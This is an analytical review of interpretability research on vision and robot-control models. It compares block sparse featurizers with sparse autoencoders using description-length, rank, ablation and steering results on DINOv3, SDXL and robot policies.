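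Some published BSFs barely reach these floors. The Vanilla BSF that Chang and Krutsylo trained with 4,096 blocks explained 80.4% of the variance, just enough for classification but too little for depth. The block crosscoder that Jerpelea and Ananthram trained on layer 10 explained 71% for DINOv3 and 66% for CLIP, though the floors were measured at DINOv3's last layer and may not apply to this crosscoder.

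### Explanations as short messages

The minimum description length principle says that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it, counting the model itself. Ramirez and Sapiro used it in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) to choose the size of a dictionary and how many of its entries to use at once. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. They imagine sending activations to someone who has the decoder. If L of the D atoms are active and each value takes B bits, the message takes at most about

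$$L\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For an SAE on GPT-2, a small language model, with 65 of 25,000 atoms active and 7 bits per value, this comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text would need only one active entry, but pointing to it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.)

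Minimizing description length can also divide concepts into features differently than maximizing sparsity does. Suppose rabbits and grass each appear in 10% of patches. A featurizer could have one feature for each, or three features for rabbit alone, grass alone, and both together. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, because a patch with both uses one feature instead of two. If rabbits and grass occur independently, however, recording which features are on takes 0.94 bits per patch with two features and 0.95 with three. If they appear together in 8% of patches, the three-feature version takes only 0.69 bits. A combined feature for "rabbit on grass" therefore shortens the description only if the combination is common enough.

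A short description doesn't necessarily use meaningful parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues offer some evidence that it can, from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes directly on the images and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had features that looked like small fragments. This is encouraging, but it rests on looking at features from one very simple dataset.

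Larger units can also be harder to describe. Dalili and Mahdavi had a language model write an explanation of each feature in GPT-2 and then use it to predict when the feature would be active. Explanations of groups of six directions scored 83%, compared with 86% to 88% for three kinds of SAE.

### The four costs

Fel and colleagues extended description length to blocks. For an activation x, a tolerated error δ and a dictionary D used on N activations, the total number of bits is

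$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the support, meaning which k of the G blocks are active. There are $\binom{G}{k}$ possible choices, so this takes $\log_2 \binom{G}{k}$ bits.

The second term is the number of bits needed for the codes inside the active blocks. A coordinate with variance σ² uses ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits when its block is active. For example, a coordinate whose variance is 15 times δ uses 2 bits, and one whose variance equals δ uses half a bit.

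The third term applies the same formula to the residual r = x − x̂, the part of the activation that the blocks did not reconstruct. This allows a comparison between featurizers of different accuracy, because a worse reconstruction leaves more to encode. For their main results, Fel and colleagues set δ to 20% of the variance, which matches the minimum R² of 0.8.

The last term is the number of bits needed to encode the dictionary, divided by the number of activations. It is tiny, at about one bit per patch for 8,192 three-dimensional blocks and the roughly 250 million patches of ImageNet-1k.

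The main argument for blocks is that specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than specifying the same number of active directions individually. Specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three dimensions, the dictionary contains 24,576 directions, of which 48 are active. An SAE in which any 48 of 24,576 atoms could be active would need about 497 bits to specify them, 333 more than with blocks.

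This calculation probably overstates the difference because it treats every combination of atoms as equally likely. If an SAE's atoms always fired in the same groups of three, the formula would still give 497 bits, although identifying the groups would take only 164. Atoms that tile a manifold do fire in partly predictable patterns, which allowed Bhalla and colleagues to regroup some of them after training.

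### What the comparisons hold equal

In each published curve, Fel and colleagues hold G and k fixed and vary b. At G = 8,192 and k = 16, encoding the support takes 164 bits whether b is 1 or 3, so it can't explain any difference along the curve. Blocks with b = 3 also require three times as many coordinates and slightly more bits for the dictionary. Any overall saving must therefore come from a smaller residual, which has to save more bits than the extra coordinates and larger dictionary add.

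That is useful for choosing b, but as in the F1 test, larger blocks also get more directions and more active coefficients, so it doesn't show that grouping directions helps. A fairer test would match both, and the sweep includes a suitable pair, with 16 of 8,192 four-dimensional blocks active in one model and 64 of 32,768 single directions active in the other. Fel and colleagues don't discuss this pair, but their formula suggests that the blocks would compress better. Recording which blocks are active takes 164 bits, 500 fewer than the 664 needed for the single directions. If the BSF reached R² = 0.8, its residual would add at most half a bit for each of the 768 coordinates, or 384 bits. Even an SAE with perfect reconstruction would then need more bits in total, unless its codes were much shorter. The result would still depend on the formula's generous assumption about how atoms combine.

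Dalili and Mahdavi compared blocks and SAEs on GPT-2 with the same number of directions and active coefficients, and the blocks reconstructed less well. They replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict the next token remained. With 24,576 directions and 120 active coefficients, blocks of six retained 98.7%, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for the SAEs. The gap was larger with half as many directions and 30 active coefficients, where blocks of six retained 95.8%, blocks of two 96.8% and the SAEs about 98.7%. The improvement in reconstruction with b that Fel and colleagues found on DINOv3 therefore depends on letting larger blocks use more coefficients.

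### The best block size in 288 runs

The sweep covered nine block sizes from 1 to 32, four dictionary sizes from 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and four values of k from 8 to 64. Fel and colleagues excluded settings with more than 160,000 directions or more than 400 active coefficients, which left 96 settings for each variant, or 288 in total.

The Grassmannian BSF gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the Vanilla BSF with blocks of one to three. The Group Lasso BSF tolerated the largest blocks but left more in the residual. In general, the best block size shrank as the dictionary grew, so it depends partly on the dictionary, not only on DINOv3.

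The paper's claim that all three variants describe activations more compactly than single directions is therefore too broad. For the Vanilla BSF, single directions gave the shortest description wherever the best b was 1. The Vanilla result is also more relevant to comparisons with ordinary SAEs, because each variant's baseline is its own version with b = 1, and for the Grassmannian BSF that version is an unusual SAE without a separately learned encoder.

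The minima were also shallow, so neighbouring block sizes did almost as well. Fel and colleagues advise relying on the direction of the effect, not on any single value of b. That seems right, so the sweep supports small blocks over very large ones much more firmly than b = 3 over b = 2.

Fel and colleagues also compared the Grassmannian BSF with mixtures of factor analyzers, which had long descriptions because they give every region some weight. Keeping only the best region shortened these descriptions considerably, with little effect on R².

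### Stable rank and effective rank

The best b describes a whole dictionary, but an individual block may not use all the dimensions it has. Fel and colleagues measure how many it uses mainly by stable rank. If a block's code has variances σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … along its principal axes, the usual definition is

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_b^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

They also report effective rank, exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of the variance along axis j. Both measures equal 1 if all the variance lies along one axis and b if it is spread evenly across all b axes, but they can differ greatly in between.

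| Variances along the axes | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/16 | 3.4 | 10.6 |

In DINOv3, the mean stable rank levelled off at around 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. Fel and colleagues conclude that the average block spans two to four dimensions.

Their other measure, utilization, gives a different impression. It is the effective rank divided by b. At b = 16, utilization was about two-thirds for the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs, or roughly ten dimensions per block, but about 0.17 for the Group Lasso BSF, or fewer than three dimensions.

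The last row of the table shows that a block can have a stable rank near 3 and still use about ten dimensions. Its first three axes account for only 54% of the variance, and twelve are needed to reach 90%. If real blocks are like this, a colour map based on three principal components leaves out almost half of the variation.

Effective rank has its own upward bias, because a Grassmannian block's code picks up a little of every other concept in the patch. This adds small variances along all 16 axes, which raise effective rank much more than stable rank. The concept itself may therefore use between three and ten dimensions. The three variants also gave very different results for the same DINOv3 activations, which suggests that the measured number of dimensions depends partly on the variant.

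### Are most visual concepts multi-dimensional?

In their post, Fel and colleagues go further and say that most concepts in vision models appear to be two- to four-dimensional. They base this on an average over 32,000 concepts in DINOv3 and add that they "would not call this a final answer".

The average stable rank alone doesn't show how many blocks are close to one-dimensional, but the paper also reports that blocks rarely exceed a stable rank of 4 at b = 16. If none did, at most a third of the blocks could have a stable rank of 1 if the average were 3, and up to two-thirds if it were 2. The figures therefore suggest that most blocks use more than one dimension, provided the average is near 3. However, it is unclear which blocks the average covers. The only dictionaries in the sweep with more than 32,000 blocks had b of at most 4, so their blocks could not have a stable rank above 4.

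Even if most blocks are multi-dimensional, most concepts may not be, because a block can fill its dimensions with unrelated one-dimensional factors, as some did on synthetic data. Three unrelated directions with equal variance give a stable rank of 3, and so does a single concept that varies evenly in three ways. Stable rank can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the variances. The shape of the cloud might distinguish them, as with the cabbage and cauliflower block.

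Blocks can also use more dimensions than a concept needs. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained groups of ten directions on synthetic data without their rank penalty, effective rank was only slightly lower for one-dimensional factors (7.1) than for eight-dimensional ones (8.1). They define effective rank as the number of directions needed for 90% of the squared strength of the map from activation to contribution. This describes what a group could represent, whereas the measures used on DINOv3 describe how its codes vary. Still, the result shows that a wide block can look multi-dimensional even when its concept is one-dimensional.

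Other errors make the estimate too low. If training splits a concept between two blocks, each block captures only some of the concept's dimensions. Stable rank also gives little weight to weaker variation. In InceptionV1's curve block, the first harmonic of orientation accounts for 59% of the variance. If its two directions share that variance equally, the block's stable rank is about 3.4 as the curve rotates, even though the first four harmonics span eight dimensions.

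Fel and colleagues suggest that two to four dimensions may be natural because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. But describing a solid object's position and orientation takes six numbers, and its shape, colour and lighting add more. The figure also varies between networks that process images. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, 16-dimensional blocks from a robot-control model had a mean stable rank of about 5.3. That model also receives text and the robot's own state, which may account for some of the difference.

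Synthetic data could show how far to trust these measures. Half of the 128 factors in the recovery test were line segments, so the blocks that recovered them should have a stable rank of 1. If 16-dimensional blocks trained on the same data had a stable rank of 3 for those lines, the figure for DINOv3 would be weak evidence about its concepts.

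## Effects of changing a recovered subspace

A block can follow a concept closely even if the network never uses that block. Suppose the rest of a network depends on an activation (x₁, x₂, x₃) only through x₁, while x₃ is large on patches that show ears. A featurizer might learn x₃ as an ear feature, and this feature would pass every test that looks only at when it is active, even though changing x₃ would not affect the network's output.

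Researchers can check for this by removing, adding or replacing a block's contribution to an activation, then running the rest of the network on the altered activation. This works only if the network has layers after the altered one. Most of the DINOv3 blocks described so far come from its last layer, where a change can affect only an attached classifier or other readout.

Intervention can also help people name a feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model an empty image, switched on one SAE feature in its image encoder, and prompted the language model to describe the image. Because the image is empty, the description can't come from something that merely accompanies the feature in photographs. Their best explanations combined this method with the usual one, which relies on the images that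 activate a feature most. One could also change the coordinates within a block and see whether the description changed from, say, a nose to an eye.

### Steering inside one SDXL block

Fel and colleagues intervened on SDXL, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps to produce an image that fits a text prompt. They trained a Grassmannian BSF on it and steered blocks with b = 16 in a layer called down.2.1. According to Goodfire, the same layer in SDXL Turbo, a faster version of the model, determines the overall composition of the image. The first experiment had four steps:

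1. Find a block whose subspace seems to represent a recognizable concept, such as pretzels.
2. Prompt SDXL for an image of a pretzel.
3. Hold the block's contribution at one previously observed value during four denoising steps.
4. Repeat with other observed values, producing one image for each.

The resulting pretzels had different twists, braids and knots.

The second experiment covered hats, coffee and men, and varied each block more systematically. Fel and colleagues fitted a Kohonen map, which is a flat grid of points fitted to a cloud of data. During training, each data point pulls the nearest grid point and its neighbours on the grid towards it. They then set the block to each grid point in turn and generated an image. The brim angle, crown shape and orientation of the hat vary across the hat grid, while the milk pattern, spoon position and cup design vary across the coffee grid.

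A block with sixteen dimensions can encode much more information than one with three, the size used in most of the DINOv3 experiments. That may be why one block affects so many properties of a hat, while a rabbit's ears and face have separate blocks.

Fel and colleagues point out that the grid's axes aren't interpretable. They argue that two interpretable axes would be two concepts, each with its own direction, and that the similarity of images from the same region of the grid shows the block's organization. The axes could also be uninterpretable because a flat grid has to bend and fold to cover a cloud with up to 16 dimensions, so a step along one row can change several properties at once. As with the images between cabbage and cauliflower, the similarity between neighbours is weak evidence of organization, because neighbouring grid points have similar values.

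### What the pretzels leave open

The prompt already specified a pretzel, so the images show that the block influences which pretzel appears, but not that it causes a pretzel to appear. EPFL's earlier demonstration, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, used empty prompts to preview what a feature does. Intervening on SAE features at down.2.1 produced meaningful images, while intervening at up.0.1 produced something more like textures. If the pretzel block produced pretzels from an empty prompt, its label would be much better supported.

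A control with other blocks would also help. This layer affects the whole composition, so holding an unrelated block at various values might change the pretzel's shape too. Fel and colleagues don't report trying this.

They argue that the images stay natural because movement within the dense regions of a block's subspace keeps the activations close to what SDXL normally produces, whereas an arbitrary direction could push them away from it. They report no measurement of this and consider it evident from their assumptions. But a grid point can fall in a gap between observed values, and a value that is normal for one block may clash with the others. For example, the pretzel block might be set to a braid while another block still encodes a knot.

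Fel and colleagues also write that single SAE directions fail to follow these curved shapes, but they show no images steered with an SAE. Other work suggests that SAEs would be a strong baseline. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (*One-Step is Enough*, 2024) trained SAEs on four layers of SDXL Turbo, including down.2.1, and built an image-editing benchmark for them. For prompts such as "a leopard on a rock" and "a bird on a rock", they took the features active on the leopard and added them while the model generated the bird, subtracting some of the bird's own features. They used CLIP to measure how much closer the image came to the leopard prompt, and a standard measure of perceived difference to track how much it changed overall. Transferring 40 to 640 SAE features worked about as well as transferring 12,800 to 204,800 individual neurons.

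The same two measurements on the pretzel and hat grids would show how far each image moved and whether it still matched its prompt. Making them on SAE edits of the same size would test the claimed advantage of blocks.

Gradual changes are also possible without blocks. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) steered SAE features of an image encoder's class token by changing the patch-level SAE features that contribute to them. In one example, a bird's neck changed gradually from brown to grey with black spots. This method gave more consistent and selective control than pushing the same patches along the raw gradient, but the effect levelled off only once the edit included about 128 patch-level features. A useful experiment would test whether a few blocks could replace those 128 features.

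### Removing blocks from DINOv3 and CLIP

Jerpelea and Ananthram removed and injected blocks in DINOv3 and CLIP, using labelled ImageNet photographs. They report that blocks affect the features they represent. But most features were spread over several blocks, and the effect on the features they tested was visible only when they removed "quite a few" blocks at once.

This is the most direct sign that changing a concept in an image model usually means changing several blocks. However, the whole account is two sentences long and gives no effect sizes, number of blocks or description of the measured output. Removing many blocks does more general damage than removing one, so the result needs a comparison with removing the same number of unrelated blocks. The result also doesn't show whether the concept was split across blocks by accident or really has several parts.

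Chang and Krutsylo ran a better-documented test on DINOv3, with controls but only one block removed at a time. They first trained a linear probe on the raw activations to predict how much of each patch an object category covers, and then froze it. For each category, they took the block that best captured the object in the training images and subtracted its contribution r from the activation x. With probe weights β and offset c, the new score is

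$$\beta \cdot (x - r) + c = (\beta \cdot x + c) - \beta \cdot r$$

so the intervention lowers each patch's score by β · r. They measured how far this reduced the probe's average precision at locating the object. As a control, they removed random blocks with similar activity and size.

| Featurizer | Drop on COCO (points) | Drop on VOC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Vanilla BSF with object losses | 41.1 | 62.1 |
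| Guided Group Featurizer (GGF) | 47.2 | 81.9 |
| Random blocks, any featurizer | 0.02 or less | 0.04 or less |

Removing the unguided blocks did hundreds of times more damage on COCO than removing similar random blocks, so the unguided blocks contain something specific to their objects. However, the probe still located the objects nearly as well as it had before the removal.

The drop is small partly because average precision depends only on how patches are ranked. Suppose the probe gives dog patches a score of 1 and all other patches 0, and one block supplies a quarter of the dog score. Without that block, dog patches score 0.75 and still rank first, so average precision doesn't fall. It falls only when some other patches score at least as high as some dog patches. This may be why removing guided blocks caused a drop more than seven times as large as removing unguided ones, even though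 guided blocks captured less than twice as much of an object's contrast on COCO. It would also explain why Jerpelea and Ananthram saw little effect until they removed several blocks. Plotting the drop after removing one, two, four and more blocks would give a rough estimate of how many blocks represent a dog.

The large drops for guided blocks are less surprising because the blocks and the probe were trained on the same kind of object outlines. On VOC, removing a guided block also disturbed the probe's scores for other categories almost three times as much as removing an unguided one. Chang and Krutsylo describe these results as evidence about what the probe depends on, not about DINOv3's own computation. They didn't retrain the probe after each removal, so a new probe might find the object using the remaining blocks.

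### Removing one direction from a block

Chang and Krutsylo also removed single directions, which gives some evidence about how a concept is divided inside a block. For each of a block's 12 directions, they recorded a profile of how much removing it reduced the block's Capture of each object category. They then compared these profiles between directions in the same block, using separate halves of the images, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1.

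In unguided blocks, the average similarity was 0.64 higher than when directions of similar strength were regrouped at random. Directions in the same block therefore tend to help with the same objects. But this average includes only the blocks that best matched a category, so it is weak evidence about typical blocks.

The arbitrary axes weaken the result further. If a block has one direction for dogs and another, equally strong, for cars, the two directions' profiles have nothing in common. Rotating the axes by 45° gives each direction half of the dog contribution and half of the car contribution, which makes the profiles identical. The block then gets a perfect similarity score, although the subspace is just as incoherent as before. Guided blocks scored 0.55, slightly lower than unguided ones, perhaps because their training starts from the principal axes of each object's activations, which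 could keep different kinds of variation apart.

### Steering a robot through its camera image

The best measurements of steering with blocks come from robot control. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) studies models that take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state, and produce arm movements. These models have many layers after the one under study, and their output is a measurable position.

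The comparison with single directions is also fairer than those on DINOv3. The Vanilla BSF had 21 active blocks of three dimensions and the SAE had 63 active directions, so both had the same number of active coefficients. They also had the same total number of directions, and both trained on about 50 million activations per layer.

In the steering test, two objects lie at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction is to pick up one of them. The researchers tried to send the arm to the other object without changing the image or the instruction. Two of their edits concern vision and space:

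- The visual edit changes 63 image patches covering the table, at layer 7. Within the subspace of the selected features, it replaces each patch's activation with the one from a mirrored scene in which the objects have swapped places.
- The geometric edit adds one fixed vector at layer 23, at the position from which the model reads out its action.

For each edit, they searched for a small set of features that achieved at least 75% of the effect of replacing the full activations. They then froze the set and tested it on new cases. If full replacement moves the arm's predicted endpoint by Δ_patch and steering moves it by Δ_steer, the recovery is

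$$R = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{steer}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{patch}}}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{patch}} \rVert^2}$$

For example, if full replacement moves the endpoint 20 cm left and steering moves it 17 cm left and 5 cm forward, R is 85%. The forward movement doesn't affect R, which measures only movement in the direction that full replacement moves the endpoint.

| Edit | Featurizer | Features changed | Directions changed | Recovery |
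|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | BSF | 20.4 | 61 | 84.6% |
| Visual | Fisher BSF | 16.3 | 49 | 88.3% |
| Visual | SAE | 36.3 | 36 | 97.3% |
| Geometric | BSF | 1.0 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Geometric | Fisher BSF | 1.1 | 3 | 83.9% |
| Geometric | SAE | 1.0 | 1 | 98.2% |

The study concludes that blocks give the more compact visual edit on camera patches because they change fewer features, though it acknowledges that the SAE transfers better. But 20.4 blocks contain about 61 directions and the SAE needed only 36, so the SAE edit is more compact when measured in directions. Blocks did better at editing the word for the object. In trials with a real robot, block edits to the word led the robot to put the other object in the basket 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the SAE, but editing the word changes which object the robot looks for rather than what it sees.

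The new cases for the visual edit also differed from the old ones only in the instruction, so the result doesn't show that the selected features would work on a different table with different objects. The geometric edit was tested on new pairs of objects, but it adds a single fixed vector, which is one direction even when it comes from a three-dimensional block. It also has only two positions to distinguish. An SAE atom is enough for that, so this test can't show an advantage for blocks.

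The Fisher BSF addresses the problem of features that the network doesn't use. Its training loss gives more weight to reconstruction errors that would change the model's predicted action. If g is the gradient of the action's log-likelihood with respect to the activation, a small error e changes the log-likelihood by about e · g, and the loss penalizes the average square of this change. Ordinary squared error keeps one fifth of the weight. In the earlier example, an error in x₃ would add little to the loss, because no later computation depends on x₃. This training reduced the number of blocks in the visual edit and improved its recovery, but made the geometric edit worse.

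None of these edits tests whether positions inside a block mean what its coordinates suggest. A good candidate for such a test is a three-dimensional block the researchers found in π0.5, another of the robot models. Its coordinates vary with the x, y and z position of the robot's hand during an episode, although the model receives only joint angles. The researchers don't report setting this block to a chosen point and checking whether the arm moves accordingly.
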